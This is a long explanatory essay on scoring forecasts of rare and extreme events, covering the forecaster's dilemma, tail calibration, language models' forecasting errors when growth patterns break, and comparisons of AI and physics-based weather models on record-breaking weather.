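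Even a perfect forecast of the average scores badly if an evaluator keeps only the extreme outcomes. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C. The best forecast of the average is 40 °C. If an evaluator keeps only days above 41 °C, the average outcome is 43 °C, and the forecast looks 3 °C too low. If the evaluator keeps only days above 43 °C, it looks 4 °C too low. The apparent error grows as the events get more extreme, even though the forecast is the same and couldn't have been better. Van Velthoven and colleagues raise this point in the dispute over whether AI weather models can predict record-breaking weather.

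Lerch and colleagues also demonstrated the dilemma with full probability distributions. In their simulation, a "perfect" forecaster knew everything predictable about the outcome, and an "extremist" shifted the same forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. Over all cases, the average CRPS (lower is better) was 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 2.05 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The threshold-weighted CRPS, applied to all cases, ranked the perfect forecaster first again. The dilemma also disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, because a good forecaster can then predict most extremes.

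Forecasters outside simulations also have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of rare events. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which someone asks whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. A forecaster who expects that question only after a shortage can exaggerate the chance of shortages at no personal risk. In a case with much higher stakes, an Italian court in 2012 sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted.

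Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can fairly check every day on which Vera said 20%, because she made those forecasts before anyone knew what would happen.

### Tail calibration

A forecaster can score better than a rival and still give rare events the wrong probabilities. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' heat test, one AI model improved on the physics-based model's threshold-weighted CRPS by 61% at the most extreme threshold. Yet the probabilities it gave to such heat added up to only about two-thirds of what the heat's actual frequency warranted.

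Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong kind of tail gets an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The Brier score shows why this is plausible. Calling a one-in-a-million event impossible worsens the expected score by only one trillionth. Allen and colleagues extended the result to several scores used together.

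One proposal is to check tail calibration directly. A forecast is tail-calibrated if, as a threshold rises, it gives the right probability that the outcome will exceed the threshold and the right distribution of how far the outcome exceeds it when it does.

To check how often outcomes pass the threshold, the evaluator compares the sum of the forecast probabilities with the number of actual cases. Suppose a forecaster's daily probabilities of more than 15 mm of rain add up to 40, but more than 15 mm falls on 60 days. The occurrence ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the forecasts were too low on average.

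To check severity, the evaluator finds where each case beyond the threshold falls in the forecast's own distribution for such cases. If a forecast implies that half of all days above 15 mm will stay below 18 mm, a day with 18 mm gets a value of 0.5. Over many cases, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means the extremes were more severe than the forecasts implied, so the forecasts' tail is too light.

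Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who halves every probability beyond the threshold will still have the right distribution of severity, but an occurrence ratio of 2. Errors can also cancel in the total, for example if the forecasts are too low in summer and too high in winter. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the checks within groups that share relevant information, such as the season.

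The evaluator should plot the results at several thresholds, because a forecast can pass at a low threshold and fail at a higher one. But fewer cases exceed the higher thresholds, which makes the results there less certain. The occurrence ratio has a margin of error of about 5% with 400 independent cases beyond the threshold, and about 50% with four. If no case has exceeded a threshold, the ratio is zero for every forecast that gave any probability to exceeding it, and there are no severities to check.

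### Substitutes for waiting

**Pooling different rare events.** An evaluator can't repeat a single event a thousand times, but can collect a forecaster's small probabilities for thousands of different machines, storms and outbreaks. Suppose 3,000 independent forecasts of 0.1% produce three events, the expected number. A 95% confidence interval for the average true probability still runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. The pool should contain only forecasts in the range of interest because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate. A forecaster who gives the true probability of a 50% event has an expected score of 0.25, which is 250 times the expected score for doing the same with a 0.1% event.

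Pooling tests only whether the estimates are right on average. Estimates that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low, so a good pooled result doesn't show that any particular estimate is right. Anyone who applies the pooled result to run 201 must also assume that skill at estimating the other events carries over to this machine.

**Precursors and milder thresholds.** The new system overheated in 10 of its 200 runs, so forecasts of overheating can be scored within months. So can forecasts of 5 mm of rain instead of 50 mm, or of a one-minute shutdown instead of an hour-long one. Scoring these forecasts is often the most informative test for someone who runs only one system. It doesn't test the step from the precursor to the harm, such as whether the alarm and the shutdown fail together. Forecasts can also do well at a mild threshold and still be wrong about more extreme events, as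 the rainfall forecasts with the logistic curve showed.

**Simulated worlds.** *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) presents a benchmark based on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. The simulator then plays on and provides the answers, so nobody has to wait years for a war or a collapse. In one analysis the paper cites, the model gave each civilisation's treasury only a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but at the longest horizons about half did.

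Lee and colleagues also propose replaying the same world many times with different random numbers and scoring a forecast against the event's frequency. This would remove much of the problem with scoring against a single outcome. If an event occurred in 10 of 10,000 replays, or 0.1%, one question would be enough to show that a forecast of 1% was clearly too high. They plan this for future work, but the current release scores each forecast against one continuation.

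The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no forecasting questions, but they come from only 11 games, so many of the answers are connected. Its ranking of 30 models correlated at 0.43 with their ranking on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions, which suggests that the two test some of the same skills, but a model could still do well on one and badly on the other. The game also has fixed rules and scripted opponents. A simulator can test how well a forecaster reasons about the disasters its designers included, but not whether the forecaster would think of something they left out, such as a cracked pipe.

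### What a reliability claim should report

Anyone who claims that a system's small probabilities are reliable should report:

- how many forecasts fell in the range that matters, such as below 1%, and how many of those events happened;
- how many of the outcomes were independent, counting one heatwave or one shared power failure once;
- how the evaluators chose the questions, with every forecast included whether or not the event occurred, and each one recorded before the outcome was known;
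- which score and baseline they used, how they treated estimates of zero, and whether they chose the score in advance;
- the occurrence ratio at several thresholds, with margins of error, and the severity check where the forecast is of a quantity;
- which data they used to decide what had happened, and whether another source changes the result, as it did for Van Velthoven and colleagues, whose rankings of temperature forecasts could reverse;
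- the smallest probability that the outcomes can actually test, and any precursor or simulation they relied on below it.

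## Forecasts when the pattern in the data breaks

A forecaster with thousands of forecasts that scored well can still fail badly when the process behind the data changes, because those forecasts were scored on the old process. Extrapolating the trend gives estimates that are far too high if growth stops, and using old base rates gives estimates that are far too low if change speeds up.

### An epidemic that may stop doubling

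Suppose a city reports 1,000 new cases of a disease this week, and the number has been doubling every week. Eight more doublings would bring it to 256,000. But the growth might stop, perhaps because people start staying at home. If new cases double for four more weeks, stay level for one and then halve every week, the city will report only 2,000 in week eight.

In a simplified example, there will be 2,000 cases if the pattern breaks and 256,000 if it continues. A forecaster has to state the 90th percentile, the number that cases have a 90% chance of not exceeding. If the forecaster puts the chance of a break at 89%, the 90th percentile is 256,000. At 91%, it is 2,000, so a change of two percentage points in the forecaster's belief divides the estimate by 128.

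Pinball loss for the 90th percentile gives the same turning point, a 10% chance that growth continues. A forecast of 256,000 has a loss of 0.1 × 254,000, or 25,400, if growth breaks, while a forecast of 2,000 has a loss of 0.9 × 254,000, or 228,600, if growth continues. Either forecast has zero loss if it is correct.

| Chance of a break | Expected loss for saying 256,000 | Expected loss for saying 2,000 |
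|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,700 | 114,300 |
| 80% | 20,320 | 45,720 |
| 90% | 22,860 | 22,860 |
| 95% | 24,130 | 11,430 |

So a very high 90th percentile can be correct. With an 80% chance of a break, 256,000 is the right answer, even though the outcome will be far below it four times out of five. It is wrong if the forecaster underrates the chance of a break or extrapolates to a number that no city could reach. In a city of one million, weekly doubling would bring the total to 1,023,000 cases by week nine, so the doubling has to stop before then unless people can catch the disease twice.

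### Stronger models, larger errors

Merrill and colleagues tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on series of this kind. They showed each model the early part of a series and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a later value. They scored the answers with the CRPS, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their positions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model was always more accurate, and −1 that it was always less accurate.

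The study began with the Freeciv game worlds that Lee and colleagues turned into a benchmark. More capable models gave better forecasts 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead, the longest distance. At that distance, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was negative for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, which all often fall during a game. It ranged from −0.46 for treasury to −0.10 for cities. The correlation was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score.

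To look for the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that moves people between susceptible, infected and recovered groups. They gave the language models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cut transmission by 30–70%. More capable language models again gave worse forecasts. In a control, where the series grew in a straight line before dropping, more capable models did better. They also did better when the drop was permanent, with a correlation of +0.70 between capability and performance.

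A crash alone therefore doesn't produce the effect. The researchers conclude that the crash must follow accelerating growth. They didn't test accelerating growth that continues, where bold extrapolation would presumably work well.

The next tests used real data on COVID-19 cases, US house prices up to the end of 2005, consumer prices during hyperinflation, and weekly measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. For each of the 1,339 measles series, the models received 12 weeks of history, starting from the late-summer low.

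| Series | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Game worlds | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Game worlds | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | 30–210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | 30–210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19, 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
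| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

### The 90th percentile

The researchers scored each percentile separately and found most of the problem in the 90th. For the four game quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest distance to −0.57 at the longest. For measles, it fell from +0.63 at two weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. The correlation at the 10th percentile changed much less. More capable models detected the growth and raised their upper estimates to match it, but left their lower estimates roughly where they were.

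Most of those upper estimates were still too low. About 90% of outcomes should fall below a forecaster's 90th percentile. On average across the models, only 21% did in the measles test at 16 weeks, and 61% did in the games at 210 turns. More capable models came closer to 90% on both.

The more capable models scored worse on average because some of their misses were enormous. A 90th percentile that is 500 cases too low adds 450 to the pinball loss, while one that is a million cases too high adds 100,000, as much as 222 of the smaller misses. On the measles test, the best models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini and two other fairly capable models had averages above 100,000. Merrill and colleagues attribute the result to overshooting in routine seasons, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with upper estimates that were usually too low. It is safer to conclude that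 more capable models make larger errors on average than that they usually overshoot.

### The same forecasts under two scores

For the game quantities that often fall, more capable models did worse by the CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51 between capability and performance, but the same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 by the Brier score. To calculate the Brier score, the researchers used the five percentiles each model had given to work out the probability that the outcome would exceed a fixed threshold, the median of the actual outcomes.

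A Brier score at a single threshold doesn't measure how far beyond that threshold a forecast goes. Suppose two forecasters are both sure that cases will pass 5,000, but one expects 300,000 and the other 300 million. They get the same score, however many cases occur.

For measles, the researchers tested nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine but worse CRPS. Since the CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds, most of their penalty probably comes from thresholds higher than almost any season reached.

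How much this matters to a user depends on the decision. A health agency that wants to know whether cases will exceed its hospital capacity may still do better with the stronger model, if that capacity is within the range of past outcomes. But if the agency orders beds according to the model's 90th percentile, it could order thousands of times too many. The paper recommends scoring forecasts with the CRPS, the logarithmic score, or the Brier score at several high thresholds. Judging by the measles results, those thresholds would have to be well beyond the range of past outcomes to expose the problem.

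### Model size and post-training

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The versions came in two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each size had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an "instruct" model, post-trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each version the first 60 numbers from each of 100 artificial epidemics and had it write ten continuations.

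| Version | Median CRPS, 210 days ahead | Average CRPS without the extreme 10% at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 |

Both model size and post-training increased the error, and together they increased it far more. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the error for the typical epidemic but made it at least ten times as large for 41% of epidemics. In the larger model, it increased the error at least tenfold for 63% of epidemics and also made the typical forecast much worse. Without trimming, the largest instruct model's average error was about 10^54 cases. On straight-line series without a crash, all four versions had average errors between 5 and 8.

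At 16 days ahead, post-training didn't make the error ten times as large in any of the 100 epidemics, so a test that stopped there would have missed the problem. The comparison covers one model family from 2024. It also can't show which part of post-training increased the error, because the term covers several procedures.

Time-series foundation models, such as Google's TimesFM, do a task similar to a language model continuing a list of numbers. They train on large collections of numerical series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. The study didn't include them, and its results for language models may not carry over, but they face the same difficulty if the history they receive contains only growth. Anyone planning to use one can test it on past episodes chosen by a rule that ignores what happened next, such as every case in which the series doubled three weeks running.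 Useful baselines are a forecast that repeats the latest value and one that continues the trend.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers chose COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because the pattern in each had already broken, and every artificial epidemic also contained a break. This raises a version of the forecaster's dilemma, because scoring only the series that broke favours forecasters who always predict a break, even where the right forecast was a high 90th percentile rather than a predicted break.

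The measles test avoids this problem because it includes every state-season with enough data and at least a modest peak. The full set of game questions avoids it too. These are the fairest tests in the study, but their evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests, because both 95% confidence intervals for the correlation nearly reach zero (−0.70 to −0.03 for measles and −0.72 to −0.02 for the games). But the correlations got stronger when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, so near-duplicate models don't explain the result.

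Influenza showed no such effect. The correlation was +0.14 for 50 modern series and +0.22 for historical epidemics, on which only seven models were tested. The researchers had specified accelerating growth as the trigger before testing either disease, and influenza rose much less steeply than the worst measles outbreaks. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the warning doesn't apply to every epidemic.

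A more practical objection is that the main tests gave the models only numbers, whereas a real user would say what the numbers represent. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the models' training data probably covered the pandemic. For measles, a sentence identifying the series as a communicable disease weakened the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

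Naming the domain made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. It still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times the actual value. A general reminder that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't help with hyperinflation or COVID-19.

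Most of the tests outside the games also ran the models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, but more reasoning might not have helped. In the games, the 11 models that reasoned by default had a correlation of −0.56, compared with −0.42 for the whole panel, though with so few models this could be chance. When the researchers reran three of the strongest models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning, scores at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed.

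Stronger models have come out since the study, and the trend it found may not hold for them. The benchmark paper by Lee and colleagues has the same three authors as the study, so it isn't an independent replication.

### When old base rates are too low

Questions about AI progress show the opposite error. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one of them, a rate of about 4% a year. The superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* thought this rate was too high, because the problems had existed for about 100 years on average. One solution in 700 problem-years implies a chance of just under 1% a year that any of the remaining six will be solved. He still gave AI a 40% chance of helping to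 solve one by 2030, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company might be close.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, reported that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. On 8 September OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution, but a controversial one.

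A Cambridge-led team showed in October that the Lean version doesn't match the written proof, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, still believes the Lean code contains a genuine solution.

More claims followed in November:

- **Yang–Mills.** A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted an AI proof of half of this problem, about the equations behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the proof sheds no light on the other half.
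- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of this conjecture about prime numbers, produced with the AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the Lean statement is the real problem.
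- **Navier–Stokes again.** Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a breakdown in a fluid that nothing pushes from outside. Outsiders haven't checked this proof, and it depends on a numerical certificate that the team hasn't released.

Whether the 5% forecast missed depends on what counts as "solved". The Clay institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so none of these proofs can qualify before late 2028. By a looser standard, the OpenAI proof probably counts. If it does, that single outcome still shows little about the forecasters, though it favours a forecast of 50% over one of 5% by 10 to 1.

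Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One possible explanation it gives is that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so many wrong forecasts may amount to one mistake. Another is that the usual method, which starts from a historical base rate and adjusts it slightly, may work badly in this field. The record for human forecasters is more mixed, however. Epoch AI found only one large miss among forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores, a forecast that was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth.

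Agreement between AI forecasters doesn't rule out this error. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two commercial systems estimated the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. No such treaty has existed, so both systems may have started from similar precedents, and their agreement is weak evidence that those precedents still apply.

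### Writing down the regimes

The remedy for both errors is to write down the possible regimes, make a separate forecast for each, give each a weight, and combine the whole distributions. For the mathematics problems, suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 had given a 20% chance that AI systems could now do research at this level. If they could, the chance of a solution that year was 50%. If not, it was the old 1%. The combined estimate is

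0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%

Nearly all of it comes from the regime with no record. The formula has the same structure as the correction Ord and colleagues propose for a flawed argument, with "the old pattern no longer holds" replacing "the argument is wrong".

For the epidemic, each regime also needs a range. Suppose continued growth would bring between 128,000 and 512,000 weekly cases with 80% probability, and a break would bring between 1,000 and 4,000. Assuming a bell-shaped curve for the number of doublings, the mixture gives these results:

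| Chance of a break | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 404,000 | 48% |
| 80% | 256,000 | 19% |
| 88% | 152,000 | 12% |
| 92% | 6,000 | 8% |

Between the last two rows, the 90th percentile falls by a factor of about 25, to 6,000 cases, while the chance of passing 100,000 cases only falls from 12% to 8%. You can't tell from the 90th percentile alone that this 8% chance remains, so someone planning for a rare harm should ask for the probability of passing the dangerous level, as well as the weights behind it.

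Averaging the regimes' central estimates would be a mistake. With equal weights the average is 129,000 cases, which is unlikely in either regime.

The weights can come from the methods for events with few precedents. If cases have kept doubling for eight weeks, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 50% chance that growth continues for another eight. A reference class of past outbreaks is better, if it counts outbreaks rather than weeks. If 3 of 40 similar outbreaks were still growing this fast eight weeks later, continued growth should get a weight of about 7.5% before any adjustment for the present case.

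A mixture with rough weights can still avoid the worst error, even if it doesn't beat every single-outcome forecast. In the version with only two possible outcomes, if the true chance of a break is 80%, predicting continued growth with certainty has an expected CRPS of 203,200, while a mixture with equal weights has 63,500. Predicting a break with certainty would do better than that mixture, at 50,800, and a mixture with the correct weights would score 40,640.

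Merrill and colleagues didn't test regime mixtures, so the case for them rests on this arithmetic. But their Brazilian example suggests that the prompt should require a number for each regime, because a currency reform appeared in Claude Opus 4.6's answer but didn't affect its median.

Language models may be poor at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these questions. The institute's researchers also said that a system told to assume rapid AI progress merely raises its estimates on every AI question, without working through the consequences.

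In their game worlds, Lee and colleagues changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold, then told nine models about the change. This information brought all nine models' forecasts slightly closer to what happened in the altered game. In a separate control, however, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.17 to 0.36 when the prompt described the change of government.

### Detecting a break in time

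Change-detection methods test whether a break has already happened. In CUSUM, a common one, the analyst keeps a running total. Each week, the analyst divides the probability of the new data after a break by their probability under the old pattern, adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. A threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6, keeps false alarms at least 100 weeks apart on average, but an agency that watches 50 regions could still get one every two weeks.

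The alarm sounds sooner when the change is large relative to the noise. Suppose reporting is so erratic that when cases double in a week, the reports often show anything from no growth to a quadrupling. If cases switch from doubling to halving each week, the total rises by about 2 per week, and the alarm takes about three weeks. By then, a forecast that assumed continued doubling is 64 times too high. If growth only slows from 100% a week to 50%, the total rises by less than 0.1 per week, and the alarm takes most of a year. Real delays are likely to be longer, because these figures assume that the analyst knows what kind of change to look for and that reports arrive immediately.

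A detector can find a break in the pattern only after it happens. In the artificial epidemics, the public-health measure came at least ten days after the end of the data given to the models, so that data contained no sign of it. A detector would have helped only someone who kept updating the forecast as new data came in.

Detection is much slower still for rare failures. If a machine's rate of serious failure doubled from 1 in 300 runs to 1 in 150, detecting the change with the same method would take roughly 3,000 runs, about 20 of which would end in a serious failure. The engineer responsible for run 201 can't wait that long, but can spot a possible regime change before the first failure by checking the maintenance log, which records the component swap after run 150.

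## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather is the best-measured test of how AI systems perform beyond the data they learned from. Weather services can score forecasts for the whole planet twice a day, whereas the engineer has one machine and no failures to score. Archives hold the previous record for every place, outcomes are known within days, and there is usually a physics-based forecast of the same weather for comparison.

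Most of the tests use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 divides the world into grid cells, and researchers typically count a new record when a cell gets hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any earlier year since 1979. After 39 years of data, each monthly record would have about a 1 in 40 chance of being broken the next year, even in a stable climate. A quarter-degree grid has about 2.9 million of these records for heat alone on land outside Antarctica, so enough are broken worldwide to evaluate forecasts of events that are unprecedented where they happen.

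### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by controlling an AI weather model's training data. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For another five copies, they deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly the Category 3–5 cyclones. As a control, they deleted a random quarter of the data for five more copies but kept all the strong cyclones.

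The researchers then had the models forecast 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa. The full-data models and the controls did fairly well but somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The models trained without strong cyclones barely got below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken.

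The usual checks would have missed this problem because all three sets of models were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 mph in a day. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in their forecasts indicated the error.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help the models forecast Category 5 tropical cyclones, probably because a different mechanism drives those storms. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the models forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than models trained on no strong tropical cyclones. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms,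 the models missing only that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as the full-data models.

The same kind of transfer may explain successful AI forecasts of extreme rain in Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that 144 mm fell at Dubai Airport on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) attribute this to transfer from similar storms in other regions, which they call "translocation".

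One storm can't show how often translocation works. But together with the cyclone experiment, it suggests that breaking a local record is a poor sign that an event is new to a global model. A better test is whether the training data contained an event of the same kind and strength anywhere in the world.

### The records of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared how well three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, forecast record-breaking weather. They did not modify the models. They identified 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records set on land in 2020. A single heatwave can produce thousands of heat records.

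Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The AI models also forecast too few records. The further the weather went past the old record, the further their forecasts fell short. This relationship was almost linear, as if the forecasts were capped near the old record. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

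To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also made comparisons that didn't select cases by their outcome. HRES still had smaller errors in cases where both it and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. It also caught more of the actual records for a given share of false alarms among its warnings. They concluded that AI weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation and expected probabilistic models to share it. In a press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke says that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

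### What a forecast of the average can and can't explain

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic models, which give a single value for each place and time. Developers often train such models to minimize squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose Thursday's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A well-trained deterministic model will forecast the average, 39 °C, so it will never forecast a record in this situation, even though the record is broken half the time. A probabilistic model produces an ensemble of forecasts, about half of them at 42 °C, which implies about a 50% chance of a record. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it gives either 36 °C or 42 °C.

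Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing an average with a single physical run is unfair. They say HRES has smaller errors on records because a single run isn't pulled towards the average.

That explains why deterministic AI models forecast too few records and fall further short of the bigger ones, but it doesn't explain the whole result. In the example, a physics run that reaches 42 °C only by chance would be exactly right on half the record days and 6 °C too low on the other half. Its root mean square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, would be 4.2 °C, worse than the AI model's 3 °C. To do better, the run would have to reach 42 °C on more than three quarters of the record days. It could do that by using better information about the coming weather, or by forecasting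 extreme heat too often.

Some evidence suggests that HRES forecasts extremes too often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three deterministic AI models on the records of 2022. Zhang also led the earlier study. HRES tended to do best on the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that covered every case. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, and HRES's were mostly false alarms. The differences came mainly from miscalibration, and much less from how well each model could tell likely records from unlikely ones.

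These weighted scores aren't neutral either. One of them penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) approaches the problem by recalibrating every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them. In most cases, the AI forecasts then had more potential to predict extremes than the physics-based ones. But the recalibration used the test data, so real forecasts might not achieve all of that potential.

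### Probabilistic models and record heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two probabilistic AI models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw output.

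| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, 72 hours ahead | Records above every member | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The raw ECMWF ensemble gave records too little probability, and the AI models' probabilities were about right, judging by the occurrence ratio, which is ideally 1. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the ECMWF ensemble had predicted 36 or even 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, particularly GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

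The corrected ECMWF ensemble is a fairer comparison for the AI models than the raw ensemble. It missed about as few records as the AI models, which suggests that many of the raw ensemble's misses came from faults that simple statistics can fix. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was still about 12% better than the corrected ensemble's, and the correction raised the probability of records too much.

Those results were measured against ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ECMWF ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But 50–52% of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. A grid cell covers a wide area and a thermometer measures one spot in it, so someone responsible for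 one town should expect many more misses than the 9–17% in the table.

The choice of reference data also changes which events count as records. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's starting estimates contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours. By contrast, in tests on 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble when scored against ERA5 and did worst of all when scored against the starting estimates. The models learn the quirks of their training data, so testing them against that same data makes them look better than they are. The station results are therefore more convincing, although both reference datasets also draw on station measurements.

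### Cold, wind and deeper records

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four probabilistic AI ensembles on 2022 data, with a coarser grid and forecasts up to ten days ahead. They measured improvement over the ECMWF ensemble with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using ERA5 as the truth. The ranges below cover all four AI ensembles.

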